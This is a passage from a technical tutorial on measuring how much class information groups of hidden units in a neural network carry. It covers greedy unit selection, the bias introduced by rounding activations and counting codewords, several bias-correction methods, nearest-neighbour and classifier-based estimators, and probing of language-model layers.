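where the sums run over the units j already chosen. The β term penalises overlap with those units. The γ term rewards dependence within a class, which is what makes XOR work. Once one XOR unit is in the group, the other scores γ bits, so a method with γ = 0 never notices it. Brown and colleagues favour a score called joint mutual information, which sets both β and γ to one divided by the number of units already chosen. It can recognise an XOR of two units, provided one of them is already in the group, but not an XOR of three, where any two units are independent within each class.

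*Layer-wise Model Pruning based on Mutual Information* (2021) uses a score of this type to shrink neural networks. It selects units by their information about the units it keeps in the next layer, rather than about the class.

### When greedy addition has a guarantee

If the information is submodular, meaning that a unit never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group inside it, forward selection finds a group of any given size with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best group of that size. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) shows that information is not always submodular, using the example of XOR, where the second unit adds nothing to an empty group but 1 bit to a group that contains the first. The paper also proves that information is submodular if the units are independent of each other within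 each class. COPY and SPLIT meet this condition.

Trained units probably don't meet this condition exactly, because features such as stroke thickness vary among images of the same numeral and may affect many units at once. *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022) covers cases that nearly meet it, by allowing a unit to add as much as ε bits more to the larger group than to the smaller one.

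Particular information is harder to fit into this framework than subset information, because it treats the other nine numerals as a single class. The numeral determines whether the "3 or 8" unit and the "odd" unit fire, so the two units are independent within each of the ten classes, and their information about the full label is submodular. But they are not independent among the images that are not 3s, where the "3 or 8" unit fires only for 8s, which are even. The "odd" unit carries 0.11 bits about the 3 by itself but adds 0.20 bits once the other unit is known, so a guarantee for the full label does not carry over to a single class.

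The guarantee also does not carry over from adding units to removing them. Suppose the class consists of two fair bits. Unit P has four levels and holds both bits, unit Q holds one, and unit R holds the other. The information is submodular, and forward selection immediately picks P, which holds both bits. Backward removal can drop any of the three units first without losing information, but if it drops P, the last remaining unit holds only 1 bit. If Q and R each had a trace of additional class information, P would be the only unit that could be removed without losing information, so even a branching search would discard it.

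*Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) confirms that picking the best observations and discarding the worst generally give different answers. Its removal method did very well in numerical tests, but it is unclear whether the method has a performance guarantee. *Performance guarantees of forward and reverse greedy algorithms* (2021) proves a guarantee for a related removal problem. That guarantee depends on how strongly the elements interact, and calculating this exactly requires checking a number of inequalities that grows with the number of possible groups, which is the kind of work a greedy search is meant to avoid.

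### Larger layers

The direction of the search matters more as layers get wider. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) looked for the units of the language model BERT that carry grammatical properties such as tense. BERT represents each word with 768 units. Removing them one at a time would take 295,296 tests, while adding units up to a group of 50 takes about 38,000. Even that is too many if each test requires training a new classifier, so they fitted a single model to all 768 units and used it to compute the score of any group. Across 36 languages, 35 units were enough on average to reach a reasonable amount of information, and two units largely separated the English past and present tenses. Because they used a greedy forward search, they could have missed properties that only show up in combinations of units.

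Mahdavi and colleagues compared greedy removal with exhaustive search on small artificial systems of ten units, including some with redundant pairs, pairs that only work together, or two equally good solutions. Greedy removal found a smallest sufficient group in all 21 runs. This fits Peña and Nilsson's distinction, since the task was to find a small group that still works rather than the best group of each size.

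With more units and a fixed number of tests, greedy removal left more unneeded units in place than a method that also removed several at once. In simulated networks of 40 neurons, three of which produced a rhythm, greedy removal still kept 24 neurons on average after 480 tests, while the other method kept about 7. Both retained the three that mattered. For a model of the fly's walking circuit with 4,604 neurons, Mahdavi and colleagues instead removed large blocks, splitting a block only if the circuit failed without it. In five of seven runs, this reached the size of a known working circuit, 148 neurons, in fewer than 100 tests. This was fast because almost all the neurons in that model are irrelevant to the task. In a layer like the digit network's, where the information is spread over most of the units, few blocks would be safe to remove.

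## Rounding activities and counting states: bias from limited data

Analysts compute particular and relay information by counting how often each codeword occurs with each class and using these frequencies as the true probabilities in the formulas. This plug-in estimate is meaningful only if codewords recur. Exact activities rarely recur, even for a single unit. When none do, each value occurs with only one label, and the plug-in estimate of I(C;Y_S) is 3.32 bits regardless of the weights, even after shuffling the labels among the images. Rounding makes images share a codeword, so the counts can show whether those images also share a class.

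### Where to cut

Hintze and Adami round every activity to 0 or 1. They previously split each unit's activities at the median, which puts half the images on each side. This gives the rounded unit an entropy of 1 bit, the most a yes/no variable can have. Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009), in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, fill their bins equally for the same reason when they analyse brain recordings.

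A cut can give high entropy and still lose class information. For example, a detector's activity might be close to 1 for every 3 and scattered a little above −1 for the other numerals. The median lies among the scattered values, so a cut there puts all the 3s and four ninths of the other images in the upper half. Only 20% of the images in that half are 3s, and the particular information about the 3 falls from 0.469 to 0.108 bits.

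Hintze and Adami came to think the maximum-entropy assumption was inappropriate for most units, and replaced the median with k-means clustering. With two clusters, the algorithm places two centres on the unit's range, assigns each activity to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its activities, and repeats until nothing changes. The cut is midway between the final centres. For the detector, it falls in the gap, so rounding preserves all 0.469 bits. The method is less reliable without a clear gap. For example, if the activities for the other numerals spread evenly from −1 to 0.8, the cut falls near 0 and does no better than the median.

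Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used fixed thresholds: 0.5 for sigmoid units, whose activities lie between 0 and 1, and 0 for ReLU units. A fixed threshold doesn't depend on the data, but a unit's activities can all fall on one side of it. A sigmoid unit with activity 0.9 for 3s and 0.6 for everything else would always round to 1 and appear to carry no information. Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU units because, as *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) explains, a ReLU network computes one linear function, plus a constant, for all inputs that switch the same units on and off.

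Amjad and colleagues also tried finer rounding, which hardly changed how the units ranked. In one extreme case, a sigmoid network trained on pictures of clothing, two levels were too few to show that KL selectivity rises from the first hidden layer to the second, but four were enough. These results do not extend to groups, because they come from single units, for which two levels and ten classes make only 20 combinations, against about 12,000 images.

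Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby could use 30 intervals per unit without sampling error because they ran all 4,096 possible inputs, whose probabilities were known. In the digit network, three units with 30 intervals each would have 27,000 possible codewords, almost as many as 15 on/off units would have.

Coarse rounding loses information. If a unit takes three levels, one for each of three equally common classes, it carries 1.58 bits, and any cut into two levels reduces this to 0.92 bits. Finer rounding avoids this loss but leaves fewer images per codeword.

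### Images that share a codeword but not a decision

Rounding also affects relay information. The term I(C;Ĉ|Y) is zero for the exact activities, but a codeword may leave the decision open.

Suppose a layer consists of one unit, and half of the images belong to class 1. The unit's activity is 0.8 for class 1, while the images of class 0 split evenly between −1 and 0.2. The network outputs class 1 when the activity is above 0.5, so it is always right. The analyst, however, rounds the activity to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0. Codeword 1 then covers three quarters of the images, and the network assigns a third of those to class 0, so I(C;Ĉ|Y) is ¾ × 0.918 = 0.69 bits instead of zero. The relay information of the whole layer is then calculated as 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits, although the layer passes on the full bit.

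One can check for this loss by putting every unit in the relay set. Relay information should then equal I(C;Ĉ), which can be calculated from the confusion matrix alone, and any shortfall is information lost to rounding. The check fails if codewords rarely recur, because a codeword that occurs once has only one decision and so adds nothing to the I(C;Ĉ|Y) estimated from the counts, whatever the effect of rounding.

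### Why counting overstates information

Plug-in estimates of entropy are too low on average. A codeword with true probability p has an observed frequency that scatters around p with variance p(1 − p)/N, where N is the number of images. Its contribution to the entropy, −p ln p, curves downwards, with second derivative −1/p. Scatter therefore lowers the average contribution by about half the variance times 1/p, which is (1 − p)/2N. Over m possible states this adds up to (m − 1)/2N, or (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) in bits.

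Mutual information is H(C) + H(Y_S) − H(C,Y_S). With K classes and M codewords, the joint variable has KM states if every combination can occur. Its entropy is subtracted, so its shortfall raises the estimate:

bias ≈ [−(K − 1) − (M − 1) + (KM − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (M − 1)(K − 1) / (2N ln 2).

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves the same result in natural units. This result is only the leading term, and it is accurate when every combination of class and codeword occurs many times.

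Replacing the hidden units with fair coins unrelated to the image shows how large the bias gets, because the true information is then zero. The table gives the average plug-in estimate from 60,000 images, calculated both by the formula and directly.

| Coins | Images per codeword | Ten classes, formula | Ten classes, direct | 3 or not, formula | 3 or not, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
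| 15 | 1.8 | 3.55 | 2.17 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 113 | 3.27 | 12.6 | 0.46 |

Ten coins add little bias. With 15 coins, the formula gives a value above the label's entropy of 3.32 bits. No estimate can exceed that entropy, so the approximation no longer holds. The direct values are still very large. Fifteen coins appear to carry more than half of the maximum 0.469 bits of information about whether an image is a 3, and 20 coins appear to carry 98% of it.

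The practical guide *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) includes a simulation with 256 possible response patterns. The bias became negligible once each stimulus had at least 32 times as many trials as there were patterns. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per numeral, so the same ratio would allow 187 patterns, enough for seven on/off units.

Units that carry class information have less bias than coins. The more general formula in Ince and colleagues counts the codewords that can occur with each class separately. If M_i is that number for class i, then

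bias ≈ [Σ (M_i − 1) − (M − 1)] / (2N ln 2).

For coins, every M_i equals M and the bias follows the earlier formula. At the other extreme, each codeword belongs to a single class, the M_i sum to M, and the bias is −(K − 1)/(2N ln 2), or about −0.0001 bits for the digits. The bias is therefore largest for groups that carry the least information, which makes the gap between good and useless groups look smaller.

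### Which steps of a search are affected

Useless units can look informative when a search adds them to a large group. The average plug-in estimate for the numeral 3 is 0.181 bits with 14 coins and 0.265 bits with 15. The 15th coin seems to add 0.084 bits, not far below the 0.11 bits that a unit for odd numerals really carries about 3s.

Comparing only groups of the same size doesn't solve this, because the bias depends on how many codewords occur. A group produces many codewords if its units fire independently, each for half of the images, and few if they fire rarely or together. A search may therefore keep a useless unit that adds many codewords and discard an informative one that adds few.

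Backward removal with plain subset information starts with groups of 19 or 20 units, where estimates cluster near their maximum possible value. Its early decisions are therefore the least reliable, and the search cannot correct them when estimates improve later, because it never reverses a removal.

With relay information as Hintze and Adami define it, the problem comes at the other end, because the ranking depends only on the remainder, which grows as the search proceeds. For a network that is always right, I_R is H(C|Y_0), and its bias is downward, approximately

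−M_0(K − 1) / (2N ln 2),

where M_0 is the number of codewords of the remainder. If five units determine the numeral and the other 15 are coins, the five have 3.32 bits of relay information, but the plug-in estimate averages 1.15 bits. Fifteen coins in the remainder are enough to identify many of the images, and so they seem to know the numeral already. Small relay sets suffer most from this. Some of the rise of relay information with group size in Hintze and Adami's plots may come from the bias, although a rise is also what theory predicts for an accurate network. If the network makes mistakes, I(C;Ĉ|Y_0) takes the place of H(C|Y_0). It also has an upward bias that works against the downward one, so the sign of the total is no longer certain.

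### Are there only ten hidden states?

Hintze and Adami use the rule that (M − 1)/(2N ln 2) should be far below 1 bit, but with M = 2²⁰ codewords and N = 60,000 images it is 12.6 bits. In an appendix they argue that the bias is still small because a trained layer uses very few of its possible states. If the images were spread evenly, they would expect the hidden layer to have an entropy of about log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits, but they report 3.319 bits. Since 2^3.319 ≈ 9.98, they conclude that the layer has about ten effective states, and M = 10 easily satisfies the rule.

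An entropy of 3.319 bits would require almost exactly one codeword per numeral. At 96% accuracy, the label and the decision share at least 2.95 bits. If the codewords keep that much information, at most 0.37 bits are left for all the variation within a numeral. For example, 93% of the 3s could have one codeword and the other 7% a second one. If instead each of the 20 units fell on its less usual side independently of the others, it could do so for fewer than one image in 500. If it did so for 5% of the images, the entropy within each numeral would be 5.7 bits.

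That is very little variation for handwriting. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* counted the on/off patterns of 21 hidden units, arranged in three layers of seven. The 10,000 MNIST test images produced about 1,200 different patterns, even though the network received only ten numbers summarizing each image's pixels. ReLU layers in sequence differ from one tanh layer, so this doesn't refute Hintze and Adami's value, but it makes ten states look unlikely.

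The value is suspicious because 3.319 bits is also, according to the same paper, the entropy of the MNIST test labels. A plug-in estimate of I(C;Y) equals the label entropy whenever no codeword occurs with two classes, which is nearly the case for 20 coins. The 3.319 bits may therefore be the mutual information at its maximum, or the label entropy itself, rather than the entropy of the codewords.

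Even a correct entropy H would not give the number of occupied states, because 2^H is the number of *equally likely* states that would have that entropy. If ten common codewords share 90% of the images equally and each of the remaining 6,000 images has its own codeword, the entropy is 4.71 bits, or 26 effective states, but 6,010 codewords occur. The bias depends on the codewords that occur. Each of the 6,000 rare codewords seems to identify its label perfectly, and if they really carried no class information, the plug-in estimate would be too high by 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33 bits.

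Hintze and Adami also clustered the unrounded hidden states and found that the best number of clusters was close to ten. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed the states grouped by numeral. This is good evidence that the layer separates the numerals, but we can infer little about codewords from it, because a unit's cut can pass through the middle of a cluster. If five units' cuts do this, that cluster can produce up to 32 codewords.

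*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* recommends reporting the occupancy (the number of different codewords divided by the number of images) and the share of codewords that occur only once. In its MNIST networks with three hidden layers, occupancy was 12% at seven units per layer, 74% at 15 and 95% at 25. Where occupancy exceeded 90%, the plug-in estimates averaged within 0.004 bits of the label entropy. The estimates also varied least between training runs when occupancy was high, so agreement between runs does not show that they are accurate.

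### Subtracting the bias

The Miller–Madow correction is the simplest remedy. The analyst counts the codewords that occur, uses that count as M in the formula, and subtracts the result. For ten coins, this removes 0.11 of the 0.12 bits of bias. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives the same kind of correction for ranking pairs of variables that differ in their number of states.

The correction works only where the bias is already small. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, it averaged 0.11 bits at occupancies below 5%, less than the variation between training runs. Above 30%, it averaged 3.7 bits and made the average estimate negative. It also subtracts too much from good groups, because it assumes that every class can produce every codeword. A layer with 6,000 codewords, each belonging to a single numeral, has practically no bias, yet the correction would subtract 0.65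 bits.

The Panzeri–Treves correction avoids this by using the formula with a separate M_i for each class. Counting the codewords that occurred with class i underestimates M_i, since others could have occurred but did not. Panzeri and Treves therefore estimate the number of missing codewords with a Bayesian procedure, then calculate the bias and subtract it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) applied this correction and another family of estimators to information measured inside language models, but still reported plug-in values in most of its experiments.

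*Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) gives this correction for a conditional entropy, with a separate count of states for each value of the condition. For H(C|Y_0), one counts the classes that can occur with each codeword of the remainder, subtracts one from each count, and adds up the results. Dividing the sum by 2N ln 2 gives the amount by which the plug-in estimate is too low. The correction suits small remainders, because each codeword of the remainder has to occur many times.

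Other corrections fail less visibly. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* tested three corrections that adjust each entropy separately, two of them designed for data in which many states have not appeared. At occupancies above 90%, the corrected estimates remained on average within 0.07 bits of the label entropy. When almost every image has its own codeword, H(Y) and H(C,Y) come from nearly the same counts, so their corrections almost cancel when one entropy is subtracted from the other.

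The paper instead proposes reducing the number of codewords by merging patterns for which the network applies almost the same linear function to its input. With at least ten inputs per image and a fairly generous tolerance, merging lowered the estimates for layers of 15 units to between 0.27 and 0.43 bits below the ceiling. The estimates for layers of 50 units stayed at the ceiling because hardly any of their patterns could be merged.

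### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Another remedy measures how the estimate changes with the number of images. Magri and colleagues describe the usual version, quadratic extrapolation, which assumes that

I_plug-in(N) = I_true + a/N + b/N².

The analyst computes the estimate from all the images, averages it over two random halves, and averages it again over four random quarters. Three values determine the three unknowns, and solving for the true information gives

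I_true ≈ [8 I(N) − 6 I(N/2) + I(N/4)] / 3.

For ten coins and ten classes, the three estimates average 0.115, 0.245 and 0.521 bits, and the extrapolated value is −0.01 bits, close to the correct answer of zero. For 15 coins, they average 2.17, 2.64 and 2.95 bits, and the extrapolated value is 1.49 bits. The 15-coin estimates are already levelling off near their maximum as N shrinks, and the formula cannot fit this because it grows without limit. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* therefore fits a bounded curve, and found it more accurate and less sensitive to the choice of subsample sizes.

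The procedure isn't specific to mutual information, so one can apply it to relay information as a whole instead of correcting seven entropies one by one, as long as the remainder is small enough for its codewords to recur. The curve is worth plotting even without the fit, because if halving the number of images changes the estimate substantially, the full set is probably too small.

### Bayesian estimates

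The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek (NSB) estimator can be used even when some codewords occur only a few times. It starts from a family of possible distributions over the codewords, controlled by a parameter that makes them more even or more concentrated. It weights the parameter's values so that, before any data are seen, all values of the entropy are about equally plausible. The counts then shift the weights toward concentrated distributions if codewords recur often, or toward even ones if they rarely recur. The estimate is the average entropy under the new weights.

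NSB was especially effective in the simulations that Ince and colleagues report, but it is not free of bias. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* found that NSB's information estimates kept rising as the rounding of nerve signals became finer. NSB also has a problem with information because information is a difference of entropies. Hernández and Samengo (2019), in *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, point out that NSB fits each entropy separately, so the distributions that best explain one may not be compatible with those that best explain another. The estimated difference can even be negative. This makes NSB a poor choice for the seven-entropy expansion of relay information.

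Hernández and Samengo instead estimate the information directly, for the case where one variable has few states, like a class label, and the other has many, like a codeword. Their prior concerns how far the class frequencies within a codeword stray from the overall class frequencies. Only codewords that occur at least twice help to estimate this, because a codeword that occurs once always has exactly one label. With 20 coins and 60,000 images, around 1,700 pairs of images would share a codeword. If the two labels agreed in only a tenth of the pairs, as expected by chance, the estimate would be near zero even though the plug-in value is 3.27 bits.

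The same estimator works for relay information in an accurate network, because H(C|Y_0) = H(C) − I(C;Y_0) and Y_0 is another codeword. For a single class, the yes/no indicator replaces the label. The estimator relies on the prior, so the codewords that recur have to be representative of those that don't. This may fail in a trained layer, where untidy handwriting might well produce most of the rare codewords.

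### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels among the images destroys any relation between class and codeword but doesn't change how often each class or codeword occurs. Any information still measured after the shuffle is an artefact of the sample size. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times and compares the original estimate with the shuffled ones. If the original exceeds nearly all of them, the group carries class information. Ince and colleagues advise using uncorrected estimates for this test, because the corrections add variance and make a real relation harder to detect.

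When the group comes from a search, the test should repeat the search on every set of shuffled labels. The best of 184,756 groups of ten will look better than a typical group even if all of them are useless.

Many analysts also subtract the average shuffled value as an estimate of the bias, but this subtracts too much for informative groups. If each of the 6,000 codewords in the earlier layer occurs for ten images of the same numeral, the plug-in value of 3.32 bits is correct. After shuffling, ten images with random labels share each codeword and the estimate averages 0.77 bits, so the subtraction would leave only 2.55 bits. Magri and colleagues allow this subtraction as a last step after another correction, when only a small residual bias should remain.

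Ordinary shuffling is wrong for conditional terms because it also destroys the relation between the class and the remainder. A test of whether a relay set adds class information to the remainder should exchange labels only among images with the same remainder codeword. This preserves I(C;Y_0) and removes I(C;Y_R|Y_0). The remainder codewords must recur, because an image with a unique codeword has no other image to exchange labels with.

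The shuffled information estimator uses a different kind of shuffling. The analyst permutes each unit's activities separately among the images of one class, which makes the units independent within the class. The analyst can then compute the entropy of the shuffled codewords within each class in two ways, by adding up the entropies of the single units, which takes few images, or by counting the shuffled codewords. The two results agree with unlimited data, but with limited data they differ by roughly the bias of the original H(Y_S|C). Including this difference in the estimate cancels most of that bias. Ince and colleagues combined this method with the Panzeri–Treves correction and got accurate values with only about as many samples per stimulus as there are possible responses. For the digits, that would extend the range from seven units to 12. The method works best when the units are only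 weakly correlated within a class.

Neither procedure tests whether the network has learned anything. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* trained networks on shuffled labels and measured their information about the true labels. The inputs were points in a plane, in seven classes with a total entropy of 2.64 bits. A network with 25 units in each of three layers classified only 16% of the test points correctly, but its on/off patterns still carried 2.43 bits, compared with 2.54 after normal training. With five units per layer, the patterns carried 1.41 bits after training on shuffled labels and 1.95 after normal training. Points of the same class lie close together, so any fine division of the plane separates the classes fairly well. Much of this information is therefore genuine even though training did not produce it.

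### Held-out images

Measuring on images the network did not see in training prevents memorised images from raising the estimate. The bias from counting remains, and can be larger because there are fewer of these images. With the 10,000 MNIST test images, the formula gives a bias of 0.66 bits for ten coins, six times the value for the training set.

A more useful approach is to estimate the frequency of each class within each codeword, q(c|y), from one set of images and test these frequencies on a second set. The average of log₂ 1/q(c|y) over the second set measures how badly they predict the labels. Subtracting this average from H(C) gives an information estimate that is too low on average, because errors in the frequencies can only make the predictions worse. The plug-in estimate is usually too high, so the true value usually lies between the two. Codewords that appear only in the second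 set need a rule, such as using the overall class frequencies. No class should get a frequency of zero for any codeword, since a single image of that class with that codeword in the second set would make the average infinite.

For H(C|Y_0), which is used to compute relay information, the directions are reversed, so the plug-in value is too low and the held-out value is too high. The two values bracket the true entropy for remainders of any size, but the bracket becomes wide when most codewords in the second set are new.

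Splitting the images also protects against the upward bias from searching for the best group. If we select the group on one half of the images and measure it on the other, the chance errors that favored it during selection do not carry over. The measurement on the second half still has its own counting bias, which requires a correction or a held-out score.

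## Estimating information without counting states

Rounding discards detail, and a group of more than about a dozen on/off units has too many codewords to estimate their frequencies reliably from 60,000 images. Several estimators avoid both problems by using the unrounded activities. They treat the images as a sample of all the handwriting the network might be given, and rely on the assumption that images with similar activities have similar class probabilities. An assumption like this is necessary because two images hardly ever produce exactly the same activities.

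### Nearest neighbours

Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, gives an estimator for a discrete variable, such as a label, and a continuous one, such as the activities of a group of units. For each image, it finds the k-th nearest image of the same class and counts the images of any class, m, that are at least as close. If the class has N_c of the N images, the image contributes

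ψ(N) − ψ(N_c) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and the estimate is the average contribution. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects for chance when k and m are small.

With k = 3 and ten equally common numerals, an image of a 3 whose three nearest images are all 3s has m = 3 and contributes ln 10 nats, or 3.32 bits. If the third-nearest 3 is only the sixth-nearest image, the contribution drops to 2.19 bits. If the activities are unrelated to the numeral, m averages about 30 and the contributions average about zero. For particular information, the other nine numerals count as one class. Perfect separation then gives 3.32 bits for each 3 and 0.15 bits for each image of another numeral, for an average of 0.469 bits, the maximum.

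Ross compared this estimator with equally filled bins on simulated data in three classes. Setting k = 3 worked well throughout. The best bin size was about 100 points for one distribution and 600 for another, although both data sets had 10,000 points. An analyst could not have worked out which size to use from any simple statistic of the data.

The formula fails when many activities are exactly equal, as with ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input. Suppose a unit is silent for half of the images of every numeral. If it is silent for a particular image of a 3, the third-nearest image of a 3 is at distance zero, along with 30,000 other images, and the image contributes about −10 bits instead of zero. In *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017), Gao, Kannan and colleagues solve this by replacing k with the number of images that share both the class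 and the activity wherever the distance is zero. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, provided k grows too, but much more slowly. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the approach to conditional information, which could be used to estimate in one step what a relay set adds to the remainder.

Gao and colleagues tested at most six dimensions, and these methods break down on wide groups. Suppose one unit has an activity of 0.25 for every 3 and −0.25 for everything else, while 19 useless units have activities spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1. The estimate for the useful unit alone is the full 0.469 bits. For all 20 units, the distance between two images is their largest difference in any unit. A 19-dimensional cube has to extend about 0.67 in every direction from its centre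 to contain three of the 6,000 3s. The useful unit's gap of 0.5 is smaller than that, so it doesn't affect which images count as neighbours, and the estimate falls to about zero. This error is in the opposite direction from the plug-in estimate's, and it could lead a search to rate an informative group as worthless.

In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) report that estimation usually breaks down at around ten dimensions in total. Information can be easier to estimate in trained layers than in the example, because their units vary together and images of a class cluster. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found a nearest-neighbour method impractical on raw images but very effective on features that a network had learned from CIFAR-10.

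### Turning a classifier's loss into a bound

A classifier scales better, because it can learn to ignore useless units. Let q(z|y) be the probability that some classifier assigns to the answer z ("3" or "not 3") after reading the activities y of the group. Its expected log loss is

L = E[log₂ 1/q(Z_i|Y_S)] = H(Z_i|Y_S) + D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true class probabilities to the classifier's. D is never negative, and it is zero only if the classifier's probabilities are correct. Therefore

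I(Z_i;Y_S) ≥ H(Z_i) − L.

The bound holds for any classifier, however inaccurate, including a table of class frequencies for each codeword and a small neural network that takes the exact activities as input. However, L has to be the loss on new images, because a flexible classifier can memorise the images it was fitted to.

Suppose a classifier reads five hidden units and always gives one of two probabilities that the image is a 3. The results on 10,000 held-out images, 1,000 of them 3s, are as follows.

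| Probability given to "3" | Images | Actual 3s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 780 |
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 220 |

A 3 in the top row costs log₂ (1/0.8) = 0.32 bits, and any other numeral there costs log₂ (1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. In the bottom row, the costs are 5.64 bits for a 3 and 0.029 bits for any other numeral. The average loss is

(780 × 0.32 + 220 × 2.32 + 220 × 5.64 + 8,780 × 0.029) / 10,000 = 0.226 bits.

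The five units therefore carry at least about 0.469 − 0.226 = 0.243 bits about whether an image is a 3, or 52% of the maximum.

The bound has to be computed from the loss because classifiers with the same accuracy can have different losses. The classifier above is right 95.6% of the time if it answers "3" whenever the probability exceeds one half. If it gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001 to the same two sets of images, its accuracy would not change, but its loss would rise to 0.368 bits and the bound would fall to 0.101 bits. A classifier that always answers "not 3" is right 90% of the time without using the units at all.

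### What the group adds to the rest of the layer

Two classifiers can estimate the information that a relay set adds to the remainder. One reads only Y_0 and has loss L_0, and the other reads the whole layer and has loss L_Y. Since

I(Z_i;Y_R|Y_0) = H(Z_i|Y_0) − H(Z_i|Y),

the estimate is L_0 − L_Y. Each loss exceeds its entropy by that classifier's own error, D_0 or D_Y, so the estimate is off by D_0 − D_Y, which can have either sign.

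Suppose the entropy of the class is 0.10 bits given the remainder and 0.06 bits given the whole layer, so the relay set adds 0.04 bits. If the classifier for the remainder is poor and the losses are 0.16 and 0.07, the estimate is 0.09 bits, more than twice the true value. If the classifier for the whole layer overfits and the losses are 0.11 and 0.13, the estimate is −0.02 bits. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) also notes that any estimate based on the difference between two such losses can be too high or too low. In the paper's tests on 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, the estimates were 4.19 nats for a true value of 4.13 and 104.18 nats for a true value of 106.29.

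The relay set can add at most H(Z_i|Y_0), which is at most L_0, so the loss of the remainder's classifier is by itself a valid upper bound. If a classifier that reads the other 15 units has an expected loss of 0.05 bits, the five units in the relay set can add at most 0.05 bits, however informative they are alone.

Estimating relay information requires a different pair of classifiers. For exact activities, the particular relay information equals I(Z_i;Ẑ_i|Y_0), where Ẑ_i is the network's yes/no decision about class i. One classifier therefore takes Y_0 as input, and the other takes Y_0 and Ẑ_i instead of Y_0 and the relay set. The difference between their losses is again an estimate rather than a bound.

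### Information that a limited reader can use

Fifteen exact activities may determine the numeral for a decoder of unlimited power even if no practical classifier can recover it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the reader part of the definition. An analyst first chooses a family V of classifiers. The remaining uncertainty H_V(C|Y) is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V achieves when it reads Y, and the usable information is

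I_V(Y→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|Y).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, it can be much lower. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but someone with limited computing power and no key can use none of it.

V is often the set of linear classifiers, which multiply each activity by a weight, add the products and convert the totals to probabilities. This changes the results for XOR, where only the two units together determine the class. No weighted sum separates 00 and 11 from 01 and 10, so the best linear classifier gives both classes a probability of one half.

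| Bits that Y₁ adds once Y₂ is known | COPY | XOR | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear classifiers | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A linear reader thus distinguishes XOR from SPLIT, where each unit holds one digit of the class, while relay information does not. But a linear reader doesn't exclude all synergy. For example, the units for "3 or 8" and "odd" are both on exactly when the numeral is 3, and a weighted sum can detect that.

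Usable information can also increase from one layer to the next. A linear reader gets 0 bits from the XOR layer. If the next layer has an "either on" unit and a "both on" unit, the reader gets 1 bit from it, because the class equals the first unit's activity minus the second's. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a representation can have high total information but low usable information if it encodes the label nonlinearly.

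Linear classifiers suit the digit network because its output units also take weighted sums of the hidden activities. If more hidden layers follow the one being measured, the network can extract information that a linear classifier misses, so a more flexible family of classifiers is appropriate.

### Conditional probing

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal activities. Researchers who study language models often compare a layer with a baseline by training a probe on each and subtracting the scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this penalises a layer for lacking what the baseline already has. In SPLIT, for example, each unit alone gives 1 bit, so the difference is zero, as in COPY. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the layer together. The difference between these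 two scores estimates the conditional usable information, I_V(layer→label | baseline). With Y_0 as the baseline and Y_R as the layer, this is the two-classifier method above.

Conditional usable information is never negative if the family includes classifiers that ignore the added activities. A negative estimate therefore results from fitting error or sampling error.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to predict each word's part of speech, in 17 categories, from the layers of RoBERTa. This language model has 12 layers above its word embeddings, which represent each word without its context. Ordinary subtraction gave 0.219 bits at layer 4 and 0.210 at layer 7, while conditional probing gave 0.226 bits at both. The later layer had therefore lost only information that the embedding already provides. In ELMo, an older model, conditional probing reduced the gap between the two contextual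 layers from 0.04 to 0.02 bits.

### Choosing units in a language model

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues scored every group in their forward search through BERT with a single model, which describes the activities instead of predicting the label. For each value of a grammatical property, such as past or present tense, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the activities of all the units. Deleting the other units' means, variances and covariances gives the distribution for a smaller group without further fitting. Bayes' rule then turns the distributions into probabilities for each value, and the log loss gives the bound.

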